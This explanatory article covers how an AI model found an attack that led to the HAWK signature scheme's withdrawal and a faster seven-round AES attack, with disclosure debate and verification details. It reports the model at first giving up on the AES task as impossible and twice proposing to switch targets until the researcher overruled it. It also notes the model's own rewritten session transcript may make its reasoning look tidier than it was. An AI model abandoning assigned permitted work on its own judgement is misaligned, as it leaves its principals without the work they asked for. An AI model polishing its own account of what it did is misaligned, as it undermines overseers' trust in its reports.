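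Anthropic says it also consulted academics to confirm its findings, but it doesn't name them or describe what they checked for HAWK, so the consultation adds little to the designers' confirmation.

Apon was the first to confirm the result publicly, saying in a reply to the announcement that it checked out independently for him. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), writing in a security company's newsletter, puts his reply about five hours after the announcement, while Ivezic says only that it came "within hours". Neither says what Apon checked. Five hours would have been enough to follow the main argument or, with a large server ready, to recover one HAWK-256 key, but it would have been a short time to check every step of the appendices. His reply is a useful quick check by an expert, but the HAWK team had weeks to examine the attack.

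### Whether anyone has reproduced it

On 29 July, The Hacker News looked for an independent run of the full HAWK-256 recovery and found none. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), a blog article dated 8 August, reported the same. Apon or the HAWK team may have run the program, but neither is known to have published a recovered key.

No one has published a recovery of a HAWK key that Anthropic had never seen, which leaves a gap in the demonstration. The gap is less worrying because anyone with a 96-core server can repeat the experiment in an afternoon, and a failure would have been worth reporting. Researchers also had less reason to repeat it once HAWK's designers had confirmed the attack and withdrawn the scheme.

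Other researchers have found weaker attacks on HAWK by different methods. Hengyi Luo, who helped find the extra public symmetries in 2024, disclosed one on pqc-forum that GPT-5.6 had produced with little human guidance. According to Ivezic, the draft was dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic published. For HAWK-512, this attack requires a solver for an approximate version of the shortest vector problem in 385 dimensions, compared with 257 for Anthropic's.

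In *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, submitted two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) also arrived at 385 dimensions. Their method converts the HAWK-512 problem into one about a 768-dimensional lattice, with ordinary spacing in 513 directions and about 1.4 times that spacing in the other 255. Straznickas and Weis had calculated the same shape for the weaker version of their own attack, which uses conjugation instead of the sign flip.

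The match supports that part of Anthropic's mathematics, but it doesn't test the sign flip, which gives the full attack its advantage. Neither of these other attacks reproduces Anthropic's result.

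## Disclosure to HAWK's designers and the scheme's withdrawal

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. It did not give the exact date in June, so the designers had the attack for between four and eight weeks before the public did. During that time, other cryptographers kept working on HAWK, presumably without knowing about the attack, and several released their own results. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

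| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | NIST admits HAWK to the third round |
| June | Anthropic sends the attack to HAWK's designers |
| 25 June | Nelson and colleagues submit their "Guessing Game" attack |
| 30 June | They concede that it is probably much slower than they had argued |
| 5 July | Saarinen submits a paper on why it is slower |
| 17 July | Date on the draft of Hengyi Luo's attack |
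| 28 July | Anthropic publishes its attack |
| 29 July | HAWK's designers withdraw the scheme |
| 30 July | Mureau and Pellet-Mary submit their attack; Cong Ling responds on pqc-forum |
| 3 August | Anthropic submits its paper to the Cryptology ePrint Archive |

### The announcement and the withdrawal

Anthropic also gave advance copies to US government and industry partners, which it didn't name, and discussed the implications with them. It didn't say whether anyone at NIST, a US government agency, received a copy.

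On 28 July Weis announced the attack on pqc-forum, and Anthropic put the papers online the same day. In his post he credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding the attack "with minimal technical guidance from people", as quoted by Qtonic Quantum. He gave the new gate counts for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 and wrote that the attack does not affect Falcon, ML-DSA or other lattice schemes. Apon confirmed the result that evening. About 17 hours after Weis's post, the HAWK team announced in the same thread that it was withdrawing the scheme.

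On 29 July The Hacker News reported that NIST still listed HAWK as a candidate and that nobody had said publicly whether the scheme would change. It updated the article later that day to report HAWK's withdrawal.

NIST then marked HAWK as withdrawn on its list of third-round candidates, 76 days after admitting it. None of the eight remaining schemes relies on lattices, so any that NIST selects will be based on other mathematics, as NIST said it preferred when it asked for new schemes in 2022.

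The Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post work before formal publication, received Anthropic's paper on 3 August and approved it three days later. Straznickas and Weis had not updated the abstract, which still described HAWK as a current candidate. The archive's dates can also mislead readers about who came first, because Mureau and Pellet-Mary submitted their weaker attack on 30 July, before Anthropic submitted its paper.

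### Why the designers gave up on HAWK

According to The Hacker News, the HAWK team gave two reasons for withdrawing the scheme. It had confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size needed in lattice reduction, the process of turning long arrows into short ones. It had also concluded that the straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters or moving to "higher-rank modules", would make HAWK uncompetitive.

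Doubling the parameters would have restored the security. HAWK-1024 could have replaced HAWK-512, but the higher security level would have required a new version twice the size of HAWK-1024.

But at that size HAWK loses its size advantage over ML-DSA, which NIST has already standardised. A participant in the forum thread pointed out that a HAWK-1024 key and signature together are about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA. Anyone who chose the enlarged HAWK would have relied on a newer, less studied security assumption and saved almost no space. HAWK's other selling point, that it doesn't need floating-point arithmetic, would have been an advantage only over Falcon, because ML-DSA doesn't need it either.

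Qtonic Quantum takes the size comparison as a sign that HAWK was "already marginal" before the attack. That seems unfair. HAWK's designers meant HAWK-1024 to meet the highest of NIST's five security levels, while ML-DSA-44 is designed for only the second. Providing the highest level at the same size was an advantage, and the attack removed it. NIST had also chosen HAWK for the third round partly because of its strong performance.

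The other repair would have moved HAWK from rank 2 to rank 3, replacing its two-by-two secret table with a three-by-three one. This might have stopped the attack in its published form, because one of the attack's two conditions becomes a linear equation only for a two-by-two table. It would also have made keys and signatures larger, with no guarantee that the new scheme was safe. Ivezic mentions in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* that a follow-up to Luo's attack already extends its main idea to rank 4.

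Matthew Green reached the same conclusion about doubling on Cryptography Engineering on 29 July, and thought NIST was now very unlikely to standardise HAWK.

The designers could have tried to save the scheme with a revised specification instead of abandoning work they had introduced more than three years earlier, in December 2022. As Qtonic Quantum points out, the 17 hours are the time between two public messages, not the time the team spent evaluating the attack. The designers had weeks before then to check the mathematics and consider repairs, and they may have decided to withdraw before Weis posted anything.

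### What others found while the attack was private

In June, Dao (2026) publicly refuted one of the HAWK specification's secondary claims in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*. "BUFF" properties go beyond the basic requirement that nobody can forge a signature. One of them, for example, is that nobody can make up their own public key that fits another person's signature. The designers had claimed that HAWK has these properties without any extra protection, but Dao showed that the claim fails because the official verifier hardly checks whether a public key is valid. Nobody could use this to recover a secret key, and a standard transformation can add the missing properties to a signature scheme.

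The "Guessing Game" attack looked much more serious. Nelson and colleagues start from a 2025 result by Chevignard and colleagues, who turned HAWK's problem into one about quaternions, an extension of the complex numbers with three imaginary units instead of one. The attacker randomly rewrites the public key as a different description of the same lattice. She translates that description into a quaternion problem and tests whether it is unusually easy. If it isn't, she rewrites the key and tries again. One easy case is enough to recover a working key, so the difficulty of the attack depends on how often easy cases turn up.

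Nelson and colleagues argued that easy cases turn up often enough for the attack to run in polynomial time. They withdrew this claim on 30 June, five days after submitting the paper, following discussions with Apon and Saarinen. Their estimate relied on counting algebraic objects called ideals, only some of which make the problem easy. They left out the many "fractional" ideals and so greatly overestimated the chance of success. The other three assumptions had held up in independent experiments.

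Saarinen (2026) gave the full case against the attack in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* on 5 July. Nelson and colleagues had already conceded the main point, but Saarinen added a computer-checked argument that, under stated assumptions, the attack's running time grows faster than any polynomial.

The HAWK team had Anthropic's attack by the end of 30 June at the latest, the same day that Nelson and colleagues thanked the team for its response in their update. The designers therefore knew about the attack in early July, when others following HAWK could reasonably have thought that it had come through a serious challenge.

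Luo's attack is harder to date because the draft, dated 17 July, is anonymous, and Luo claimed it only in the thread that followed Weis's announcement. Luo had used a coding agent to implement the attack, and Ivezic reported at the time that the HAWK team was still checking it.

Mureau and Pellet-Mary submitted their paper the day after the withdrawal. They must have done most of the work before then, but the paper came too late to influence the designers' decision. They built on the quaternion result, which they had co-authored, as did Nelson and colleagues.

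In Anthropic's notation, Mureau and Pellet-Mary's attack needs a shortest-vector solver for at most 3n/4 + 1 dimensions, which is the same bound as Luo's and higher than Straznickas and Weis's n/2 + 1. Mureau and Pellet-Mary write their bound as 3m/8 + 1, which is easy to misread as the lower of the two because 3/8 is less than 1/2. But m is the number of steps ζ takes to return to 1, which is 1,024 for HAWK-512, and n is half of that.

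| Source of the figure | Formula | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK's designers | from their own model | 452 | 940 |
| Luo | 3n/4 + 1 | 385 | 769 |
| Mureau and Pellet-Mary | 3n/4 + 1 | 385 | 769 |
| Straznickas and Weis | n/2 + 1 | 257 | 513 |

By the usual rule of thumb, going from 452 dimensions to 385 makes one run of the solver about a million times cheaper. Going to 257 makes it more than 10^17 times cheaper. (Luo's attack may do somewhat better than this, because its solver only has to find an approximately shortest vector.)

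A factor of a million would have cut the designers' estimate for breaking HAWK-512 from 2^150 gates to about 2^130. HAWK-512 had to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, and NIST puts a brute-force attack on AES-128 at about 2^143 gates. So HAWK-512 would probably have missed its target that summer even without Anthropic. But the shortfall would have been smaller, and the designers might have saved the scheme with moderately larger keys.

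The first result in Mureau and Pellet-Mary's paper also applies beyond HAWK, to every rank-2 version of the lattice isomorphism problem in this number system. It lowers the rank of the problem an attacker has to solve over a smaller number system from four to three, so cryptographers who want to build something else on the same assumption will need to account for it.

### Cong Ling's reaction

On 30 July Cong Ling of Imperial College London, who had co-written the Guessing Game paper, wrote on pqc-forum that this was a historic moment and that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Saarinen reproduces the statement in his workshop slides.

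Ling had lost the race twice. The first attempt, which Ling and colleagues presented at Eurocrypt earlier in 2026, was an algorithm that potentially reduces recovering a HAWK-512 key to a shortest-vector problem in 512 dimensions. That is more than the 452 dimensions the designers had assumed, but the lattices have extra structure, so an attacker might find better methods. The second attempt was The Guessing Game, and colleagues using AI soon found the mistake in it. Ling concluded that humans make mistakes and are slower than AI, and wrote that in the worst case AI could break every cryptosystem people have designed.

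The claim that AI won is fair for HAWK, since Claude Mythos Preview found the best attack, which specialists had missed after years of work on the problem. But the margin depends on the model. Luo's attack, which GPT-5.6 produced, needs a solver of the same dimension as Mureau and Pellet-Mary's attack.

The mistake in the Guessing Game is weaker evidence that AI is replacing cryptographers, because Saarinen planned that work himself and took the models through it in small steps, with tests along the way. In his experience, the models can't reliably do anything very advanced from a single prompt.

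He is also less worried than Ling about where this leads. He wrote that AI "can't find bugs that aren't there", and he expects it to help prove some schemes secure. Such proofs could make the worst case less likely, although he warned that some may be too complex for people to understand.

### Whether the attack should have stayed private

Researchers who find a bug in a program usually tell its developers first and give them time to ship a fix. This custom, called responsible disclosure, protects users, since an attacker could otherwise exploit the bug before they update. Anthropic says it followed responsible disclosure procedures for its cryptographic results, although HAWK had no users to protect.

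NIST also wanted researchers to publish attacks on its candidates. In December 2025, Yi-Kai Liu of NIST wrote to pqc-forum to "encourage attempts to cryptanalyze these schemes" and find errors in their security proofs. Liu (2025) explained in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* that such work had helped NIST decide which schemes to standardise in earlier rounds and had corrected design mistakes. The wider community can't use an attack for either purpose while only a few people know about it.

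For several weeks, Anthropic, the HAWK team and perhaps some US officials and companies knew that HAWK was much weaker than its specification claimed. A device maker considering HAWK, a rival team in the competition or a government outside the US had no way of knowing. A public competition is supposed to let everyone judge the candidates on the same evidence. By that standard, the copies for government and industry are harder to defend than the designers' copy, because only the designers had an obvious part in checking the attack.

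Other cryptographers also spent part of those weeks on attacks weaker than what Anthropic had already found. They might have worked on something else had they known, though their work wasn't wasted.

The best reason for telling HAWK's designers privately first is that the attack might have been wrong, since the researcher directing the model was not a lattice specialist. Publishing an incorrect attack could have damaged HAWK's reputation and wasted reviewers' time. The designers could look for errors and correct the credit given to earlier work, and Anthropic could then publish a result the designers had confirmed.

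The Guessing Game can be used to argue for or against publishing early. Its false claim, which would have been devastating for HAWK if true, stood publicly for five days. But outsiders were able to find the mistake in that time because the paper was public, while Anthropic's attack spent at least four weeks in private review. The comparison isn't quite fair, because refuting one faulty assumption can be much quicker than confirming a long proof. Nelson and colleagues had also been open about how uncertain their claim was, which is another way to publish early without misleading anyone.

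Public review also lets other people see how experts settle their doubts. When researchers announced an earlier attack on lattice schemes, Apon, in *Improved Dual Lattice Attack*, asked them how they would handle the uncertainties in their estimates of the resources an attack needs, and whether their new methods really changed the concrete figures. He asked on pqc-forum, where everyone on the list could read the questions. The HAWK team may have put similar questions to Anthropic, but outsiders can see only the finished paper and a line of thanks.

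Keeping the attack private for a time could also have protected users of other schemes. Companies were preparing to adopt lattice standards, and until somebody had checked whether the attack also worked on Falcon, nobody could be sure that it affected only HAWK, an undeployed candidate. If it had worked on Falcon, publishing immediately could have exposed systems that would take years to replace. This reason for delay applied only until the answer was clear, and Anthropic hasn't said when that was.

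No one could count on the secret lasting, either. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles had described exactly what kind of symmetry an attacker needed, so any capable researcher or model could look for one. Luo's draft and Mureau and Pellet-Mary's paper show that others were close to a serious attack by late July, although neither used the sign flip.

On balance, a short private check with the designers was reasonable, and the delay probably did little harm. Limiting the check to two or three weeks and including NIST from the start would have kept most of the benefit and left fewer people working from outdated information. It's unclear why Anthropic needed longer. It released the HAWK and AES papers together, and checking the AES attack took two researchers nearly a month, so it may have held the HAWK paper until the AES paper was ready.

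Anthropic raised the harder question of what researchers should do when a model finds an attack that endangers systems in use, and said academia, government and industry would have to answer it together. The question became urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and withheld the details. The usual case for secrecy is much stronger for such weaknesses, because disclosing the details could harm real users.

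### Whether the standards process worked

Anthropic described its results as "cryptography research working as intended", since NIST runs its competitions to find weaknesses before anyone depends on a scheme. Ivezic agreed and compared HAWK with SIKE, an earlier candidate that was also broken late in its competition, and more severely than HAWK. Castryck and Decru broke SIKE at full size in 2022, after it had reached the fourth round.

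On Cryptography Engineering, Green called this the perfect time for a powerful new means of public cryptanalysis to appear. Much of the world is replacing its older public-key algorithms with post-quantum ones, so designers and standards bodies are already reviewing alternatives. Flaws found now are easier to deal with than flaws found after the replacement is complete, and schemes that survive will deserve more confidence.

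The outcome supports this view. In May, NIST had asked for more analysis of HAWK's security assumption, and by the end of July it had a proof, a working program and the designers' assessment. No one has to replace HAWK signatures in deployed systems.

It is less reassuring that two rounds of expert review missed a flaw that reviewers could have found with existing tools. NIST needed an outside company to run an unreleased model on HAWK, and most reviewers could not have used that model on the other candidates. Saarinen argued in his slides that cryptographers need powerful open models for this reason, and that open science "needs to resist corporate and government control".

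Reviewers would still have had most of the third round to find the flaw. If they had missed it, HAWK might have become a standard. The attack would still have been too slow to forge anyone's signature, but NIST would have had to replace or enlarge a standard that no longer met its own security level. By then, manufacturers might already have built HAWK into sensors and smart cards that are hard to update.

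## How the AES improvement was found in about a week

AES was a harder target than HAWK because cryptographers have studied it for almost thirty years. A second Anthropic researcher had Claude Mythos Preview work on it. The model found the central idea after about three days and had finished the attack after about a week. The prompts Anthropic has published contain no mathematics, but the researcher had to keep telling the model not to settle for an easier problem.

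### The scaffold

The researcher began by building a scaffold, Anthropic's term for the harness. It let the model pose a hypothesis, test it with experiments, and leave the results for later agents. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) shows in detail how one of those agents worked within the scaffold during a single session.

The agents worked in generations and had different roles. Explorers tried many known kinds of attack, inventors looked for new kinds, and a critic reviewed their work. They left their notebooks, reports and reviews in a shared folder called the board, which the agent in the released session read first. That agent also had three research papers, a table of the best published attacks on five, six and seven rounds, and a list of seven facts about shortened AES that earlier agents had proved and tested.

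This agent had 30 processor cores, 24 hours and a program that encrypted and decrypted messages under a secret key. It could ask the program only 16 times whether a guessed key was right, so it couldn't find the key by trial and error. A result counted only if it held for all three randomly chosen keys. The agent also had to name any published attack that was at least as good as its own in data, time and memory.

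Rules like these matter because language models can present an old or useless result as a discovery. Twelve results had passed the checks before this session, but each was either weaker than a published attack or not presented as an attack.

### Getting the model to try

Anthropic reports that the model at first would not engage with the problem, because it considered any improvement on AES impossible. At the end of one early run, it advised that for a different outcome "the target has to change". In another message, it wrote that it had found nothing on five, six or seven rounds "because there's nothing easy to find".

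The model stopped because it judged the task too difficult, not because it was refusing on safety grounds. That judgement was reasonable given how many experts had tried, but acting on it meant the model never checked whether a hard-to-find improvement existed.

The researcher answered with a single message, which Anthropic published. The researcher wrote that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" and that they needed a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote the instructions in its own harness to call for novel ideas. The next runs produced some new ideas for attacking six rounds of AES.

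The researcher had identified the problem in one sentence and left the model to work out a fix. Anthropic published no comparison with the old harness, so it's hard to tell how much the new instructions helped and how much the additional attempts did.

The best attack on six-round AES was already fast, which left little room for a striking result. Published in 2024, it needs about four billion chosen plaintexts and roughly as much work as 2^37 encryptions, which a machine performing a billion encryptions a second would finish in just over two minutes. The best attack on seven rounds still needed work equivalent to 2^99 encryptions. The researcher asked, "why not do aes-128 r7?", and added that the whole point was to beat existing approaches.

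Over the next three days the model wrote several hundred million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the researcher sent three substantive prompts:

- A few hours in, the model was still searching for simple attacks. The researcher told it that "we want to find new attacks".
- The next morning, the model wanted to switch to another cipher. The reply was "no we don't want to change the targets", with a reminder that the result had to be worth publishing.
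- That night, the researcher sent some encouragement: "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

The model found the key idea, which it named the Möbius Bridge, about three days after the switch to seven rounds. Anthropic's wording could also mean three days after the last prompt, but Nasr and Carlini say the core idea took "tens of hours", which fits the first reading better. Refining the attack took a few more days. By then the model had written a billion tokens. It is unclear whether that total, or the cost of roughly $100,000, includes the early runs in which the model gave up.

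Anthropic calls the discovery fully autonomous in one place and almost entirely autonomous in another. The second description is more accurate because, although the model produced the mathematics, the researcher chose seven-round AES as the target and twice overruled the model when it proposed switching to another. Without the researcher, the model would probably have spent the week on a different cipher.

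### An agent with a different assignment

The released document is a rewritten transcript, although it is described in its title as a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Claude Mythos Preview rewrote the original to make it easier to follow. According to Anthropic, the rewrite preserves every action the agent took but summarises the programs it ran and their output. People edited only the abstract.

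That makes the document better evidence of what the agent tried than of how it reasoned at the time. The model edited the account after the outcome was known, and may have made its reasoning look more orderly than it was. Anthropic also chose this session because the key idea appeared in it. Many other sessions refined the idea, extended it or checked the results.

The agent read a critic's report dated 9 April 2026, so the session took place on that day or later. It was assigned to act as an "inventor" and find an entirely new family of attacks on six-round AES. According to the brief, the great advances in the field each came from following something new through a cipher's rounds. Differential cryptanalysis, from 1990, follows the difference between two messages, and linear cryptanalysis, from 1993, follows whether certain groups of bits add up to an odd or even number. The agent was to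 ask, "what object haven't we tracked through rounds?"

A new kind of pattern that survived at least four rounds would satisfy the brief, even if it didn't beat any existing attack and couldn't be used to recover a key. The brief ended with the words "Invent a game." The model may well have written the brief itself, since it had rewritten the harness to prompt for novel ideas, but Anthropic doesn't say.

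Two parts of the brief don't fit the final result well. The brief specified six rounds, although, according to Anthropic, the researcher had already moved the project to seven. It also ruled out five existing families of attack as the main approach, including meet-in-the-middle attacks, but the Möbius Bridge improves a meet-in-the-middle attack.

Anthropic doesn't explain the mismatch, but the most likely explanation is that different agents had different targets. Seven of the twelve results on the board concerned seven rounds, and the agent's table of published attacks included a note that any seven-round attack faster than 2^99 would be notable. An inventor assigned to six rounds could have come up with an idea that suited the project's seven-round goal better than its own. It's unclear from the board when the switch happened, because the early runs also covered seven rounds.

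### What earlier agents had ruled out

The critic concluded that the previous generation had not improved on any published attack. Agents had tried about 200 variants of known methods on six rounds, and none beat the 2024 attack. Six reports had shown, in different ways, that no attack in one family beats brute force on seven rounds.

The critic did consider one result worth pursuing. The 2024 attack on six rounds recovers only 40 bits of the key by itself, and an agent had found relations between key bytes that would extend this to all 128 bits with little extra computation. This may be one of the six-round ideas that Anthropic mentions.

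Another agent had examined all 16 ways of positioning a certain meet-in-the-middle attack on seven rounds. Each required the attacker to guess the same number of key bytes, so none took less work than the others. This finding was correct, but the agent had assumed that the attacker had to guess every one of those bytes. The Möbius Bridge saves work by making one of the guesses unnecessary.

Four earlier inventors had also left notes, and each had found or examined a pattern in shortened AES, but none had turned it into a six-round attack. The new agent noticed that all four had studied AES through addition, which for bytes means XOR. None had used multiplication or division, although AES relies on both.

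### Ideas that failed

The agent first reasoned through a long list of candidates and rejected most of them within a few lines. One was to follow the ratio of two bytes instead of their difference, but the agent recalled that other researchers had published this in 2002. Another was to follow both the sum and the product of two bytes. These pass neatly through part of the cipher, but two numbers can be worked out from their sum and product, so following them would have been equivalent to following the original pair.

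It then settled on the S-box, the fixed table that AES uses to replace each byte. To build the table, AES's designers took the reciprocal of each byte in a number system with 256 elements, then scrambled the bits of the result by a fixed public rule. They chose this structure because they could prove that it gives strong protection against differential cryptanalysis.

The agent's idea was to follow a quantity that reciprocals leave alone. Mathematicians have long known one, the cross-ratio of four numbers:

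(a − c)(b − d) / ((a − d)(b − c))

The cross-ratio of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 1.6. Taking their reciprocals, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, also gives 1.6, and so does adding ten to each number to get 11, 12, 13 and 16. No combination of shifting, stretching and taking reciprocals, known as a Möbius transformation, changes the cross-ratio.

This looked promising because the cross-ratio stays the same when a secret key byte is added, which is only a shift, and when the reciprocal is taken. The reciprocal is the step that causes the most trouble for differential and linear attacks. Only the bit scrambling and the mixing of several changing bytes alter the cross-ratio.

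The agent predicted that a regular pattern of equal cross-ratios would last for two rounds, and it did in all 1,000 random trials. The pattern disappeared in the third round. A single pass through the bit scrambling made the cross-ratio almost perfectly random, with 7.97 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 7.99.

The later rounds briefly seemed to show a pattern after all, because the statistics for rounds three to six were far from what the agent expected of random data. It then realised that its expectation was wrong, because four random bytes sometimes include two equal ones, which makes a few cross-ratios much more common than it had assumed. Once the agent corrected for that and fixed a bug in its program that had exaggerated the effect, the pattern disappeared. It also concluded that the two-round pattern was only another form of what cryptographers already knew about how changes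 spread through AES.

In its next experiment, the agent found a real anomaly. It encrypted 256 messages that differed in one byte and checked whether the 16 bytes of the result varied independently. They should have after three rounds, but in 5 of 200 trials they didn't, which was far too often for chance. In a larger run, the same thing happened in 745 of 50,000 trials.

The agent eventually traced the effect to four places in the cipher where two bytes can become identical by chance, with a probability of 1 in 256 at each place. That predicts a rate of 1.56%, close to the 1.49% it had measured. But the effect disappeared by the fourth round, and one of the earlier inventors had already found a more general version of it. "Not fundamentally new. Damn," the agent concluded, according to the rewritten account.

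According to Anthropic, the model proposed and rejected several ideas in this session before arriving at the Möbius transform. It checked that idea mathematically and by computer, then wrote a report that later agents used to develop the rest of the attack.

The failed cross-ratio probably helped, because it had drawn the agent's attention to the reciprocal inside the S-box, which the successful idea also depends on. The agent had been looking for a pattern that could survive four or more rounds, but the bit scrambling got in the way each time. The bridge only has to cross one S-box, at a point where the attacker can undo the scrambling.

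### Meeting in the middle

The attack that the bridge improves uses more memory to save time. The attacker works out in advance how the middle rounds of AES can behave, stores the results in an enormous table, and later compares real data with the table.

The attacker uses 256 messages that, once inside the cipher, differ in a single byte that takes every possible value. Four rounds later she looks at one byte of each message, which gives her a list of 256 bytes. There are 2^2048 conceivable lists, but in 2008 Demirci and Selçuk showed that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them, because 25 bytes inside the cipher determine the whole list.

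The attacker sees only messages that have passed through all seven rounds, so she guesses the few key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds. Her guess is very probably right if the list she gets is in the table, and wrong if it isn't.

A table with 2^200 entries is useless against AES-128, which has only 2^128 keys. As Nasr and Carlini recount, Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir solved this problem in 2010. They considered only pairs of messages whose differences follow a particular pattern, which cut the table to 2^127 entries. They also noticed that one unknown key byte affects only the order of the list. An attacker who ignores the order and records only how often each value occurs doesn't have to guess that byte.

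In 2013 Derbez, Fouque and Jean cut the table to 2^80 entries, or 2^88 in the version that needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. They also found that most of the remaining key bytes constrain one another. For each candidate pair of messages, this left two groups of key bytes with about 256 possibilities each, and one more byte that could take any of 256 values, so the attacker had to try all 2^24 combinations.

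### How the bridge removes a guess

The Möbius Bridge removes the need to guess that last byte. The byte sits on the output side, between the table and the ciphertexts. It changes the values in the list, so ignoring the order doesn't help, and earlier attackers had to try all 256 possibilities.

Only one S-box separates this byte from the values in the table, and the S-box's structure keeps the byte's effect simple. The key byte cancels out when the attacker takes the difference between two of her values. She can then undo the bit scrambling, because the rule is public and also works on differences. Taking reciprocals once more gives her a list that matches the reciprocals of the values behind the table, except that every entry has been multiplied by one unknown number and had another added to it.

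An example with ordinary numbers shows how to eliminate both unknowns. Multiplying 2, 3 and 7 by five and adding four gives 14, 19 and 39. The gaps grow from 1 and 4 to 5 and 20, but the second gap is still four times the first. Someone can therefore recognise the original numbers from this ratio without knowing the five or the four.

The new fingerprint is a more elaborate version of that ratio. It is the same for all 256 values of the key byte, so the attacker can search her list without guessing that byte. This reduces the number of combinations for each candidate pair from 2^24 to 2^16.

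The attacker's list and the stored one are in different orders, so she can't tell which differences to compare. Comparing every possible pair would take about 2^29 operations for each lookup. Adding up all the differences doesn't work, because they cancel to zero in AES arithmetic. The model's first solution was to raise each difference to a power before adding, and then take ratios of the sums. Its second was to shift and scale both lists into the same standard form, so the attacker could compare them directly.

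### How much work it saves

Removing the guess cuts the number of combinations by a factor of exactly 256, but the first fingerprint was so slow to compute that the simplest form of the new attack would have taken slightly longer than the 2013 attack. The improvement came from refinements the model added afterwards. Nasr and Carlini calculate the effect of each in turn, and each row below includes the refinements above it.

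| Attack | Combinations to test | Table lookups for each | Total, in AES encryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derbez, Fouque and Jean, 2013 | 2^96 | 1,280 | 2^99 |
| Bridge, simplest form | 2^88 | about 520,000 | 2^99.7 |
| With the powers calculated in advance | 2^88 | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| With similar combinations tested one after another | 2^88 | 973 | 2^90.6 |
| With more intermediate results stored | 2^88 | 540 | 2^89.75 |
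| With the second fingerprint | 2^88 | 395 | 2^89.3 |

The totals follow the 2013 paper's convention of counting one AES encryption as 160 table lookups. Each of the 2^96 combinations in the 2013 attack takes 1,280 lookups, which equals eight encryptions, so the total is 2^99 encryptions.

The total of 2^91.4 corresponds to a 200-fold speedup, and 2^89.3 to an 800-fold speedup. Nasr and Carlini include the smaller figure for readers who distrust the more detailed accounting, because the later refinements depend more heavily on how one counts.

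The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Cryptographers often rate an attack by the largest of its time, data and memory requirements. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that, by that measure, the overall complexity "has not improved".

They also describe a version that does improve on this measure. It uses many tables at once, so the attacker needs more memory but fewer messages. Time, data and memory are each about 2^96, compared with 2^99 for the most balanced version of the 2013 attack. The improvement is about 6.5 times, far less than the headline figure. A machine encrypting a billion blocks a second would still need more than two trillion years to produce the messages.

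The same trick can't remove a second guess, because every other unknown byte in the attack goes through a step that mixes four bytes together before it reaches the values in the table. After that step, the byte's effect is no longer a simple stretch and shift.

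## How the AES improvement was checked

Nobody can run the full AES attack because it needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts and a table of roughly 2 × 10^28 bytes, so Nasr and Carlini had to test it in pieces. Anyone can check the HAWK attack directly by generating a key and seeing whether the program recovers it.

The researchers needed evidence that the right guess always produces a match in the table and that wrong guesses rarely do. They also had to check that the steps work together and that the whole attack is faster than the 2013 one.

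### Whether the right guess matches

The fingerprint must be the same for every value of the key byte that the attacker no longer guesses. Otherwise she could guess correctly and still find no match in her table. Nasr and Carlini prove by hand that the fingerprint is the same, in about a page of algebra that starts from the public formula for the S-box.

The algebra holds except at zero, which has no reciprocal, so AES's designers defined its reciprocal as zero. That rule affects about two entries in a typical list of 255. The errors cancel if the number of affected entries is even, but if it is odd, which happens about half the time, the fingerprints don't match and the attacker misses the right table entry.

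To fix this, the attack also computes each fingerprint with an extra zero added to the list, which makes an odd number even, and accepts a match on either version. The attack still fails when one particular unknown byte is zero, which happens once in 256 cases. The attacker can make up for that by collecting slightly more data.

### False alarms

The attack makes about 2^88 lookups in a table of 2^89 fingerprints, so some wrong guesses will match by accident. The attacker can reject such a false alarm by rebuilding the full list behind the table entry, but too many of them would cancel the speedup. The expected number is easy to calculate if fingerprints behave like random strings, but fingerprints built from algebra might have some hidden regularity that makes this estimate wrong.

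Nasr and Carlini fingerprinted three billion random lists and counted how often two fingerprints began with the same bytes. The ordinary version of the model's first fingerprint looked random, but in the version with the extra zero, the first six bytes almost completely determined the seventh. They estimate that this version has about 85 bits of randomness, but the attack needs about 91.

The model's second fingerprint doesn't have this defect. It carries about 101 bits, more than the roughly 97 it needs, so Nasr and Carlini used it for their final estimate of the computation required and their complete test runs. They had calculated the more cautious total, 2^91.4, with the first fingerprint. The second gives 2^91.3 at the same stage, so the claim of a 200-fold speedup still holds. These tests could measure only the first six or seven bytes, and the figures for whole fingerprints are based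 on the assumption that the later bytes behave the same way.

Wrong guesses might also produce lists that are not random. To test this, Nasr and Carlini took one AES key and tried all 4.3 billion values of four bytes of the last round key. Every wrong value gave a fingerprint that differed from the correct one in at least seven of its 12 bytes, and there were as many near misses as chance predicts. The second fingerprint did equally well with another key. This is good evidence, but the tests covered only one key per fingerprint and a tiny fraction of the guesses in a full attack.

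### What the Lean proof covers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The AES paper includes a Lean proof about false alarms. The proof assumes that a wrong guess produces a list of 255 independent, uniformly random bytes, and shows that the chance of the list matching any entry in the table is at most 2^-200 times the number of entries. For the whole attack, that would mean an expected 2^-23 false alarms, or about one in every eight million attacks.

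The actual attack would produce about 2^76 false alarms, though rejecting them would add less than 1% to its computation. The theorem is correct, but it applies to the complete 256-bit fingerprint, and the table stores only 13 bytes of each one. The theorem also assumes that wrong guesses behave randomly, and the evidence for that is the experiment with 4.3 billion guesses.

Nasr and Carlini acknowledge both limits and write that they "cannot directly prove the property that we actually need". Their theorem rules out a basic flaw in the fingerprint's design that would make many unrelated lists look alike. They estimate the false alarms from the measurements.

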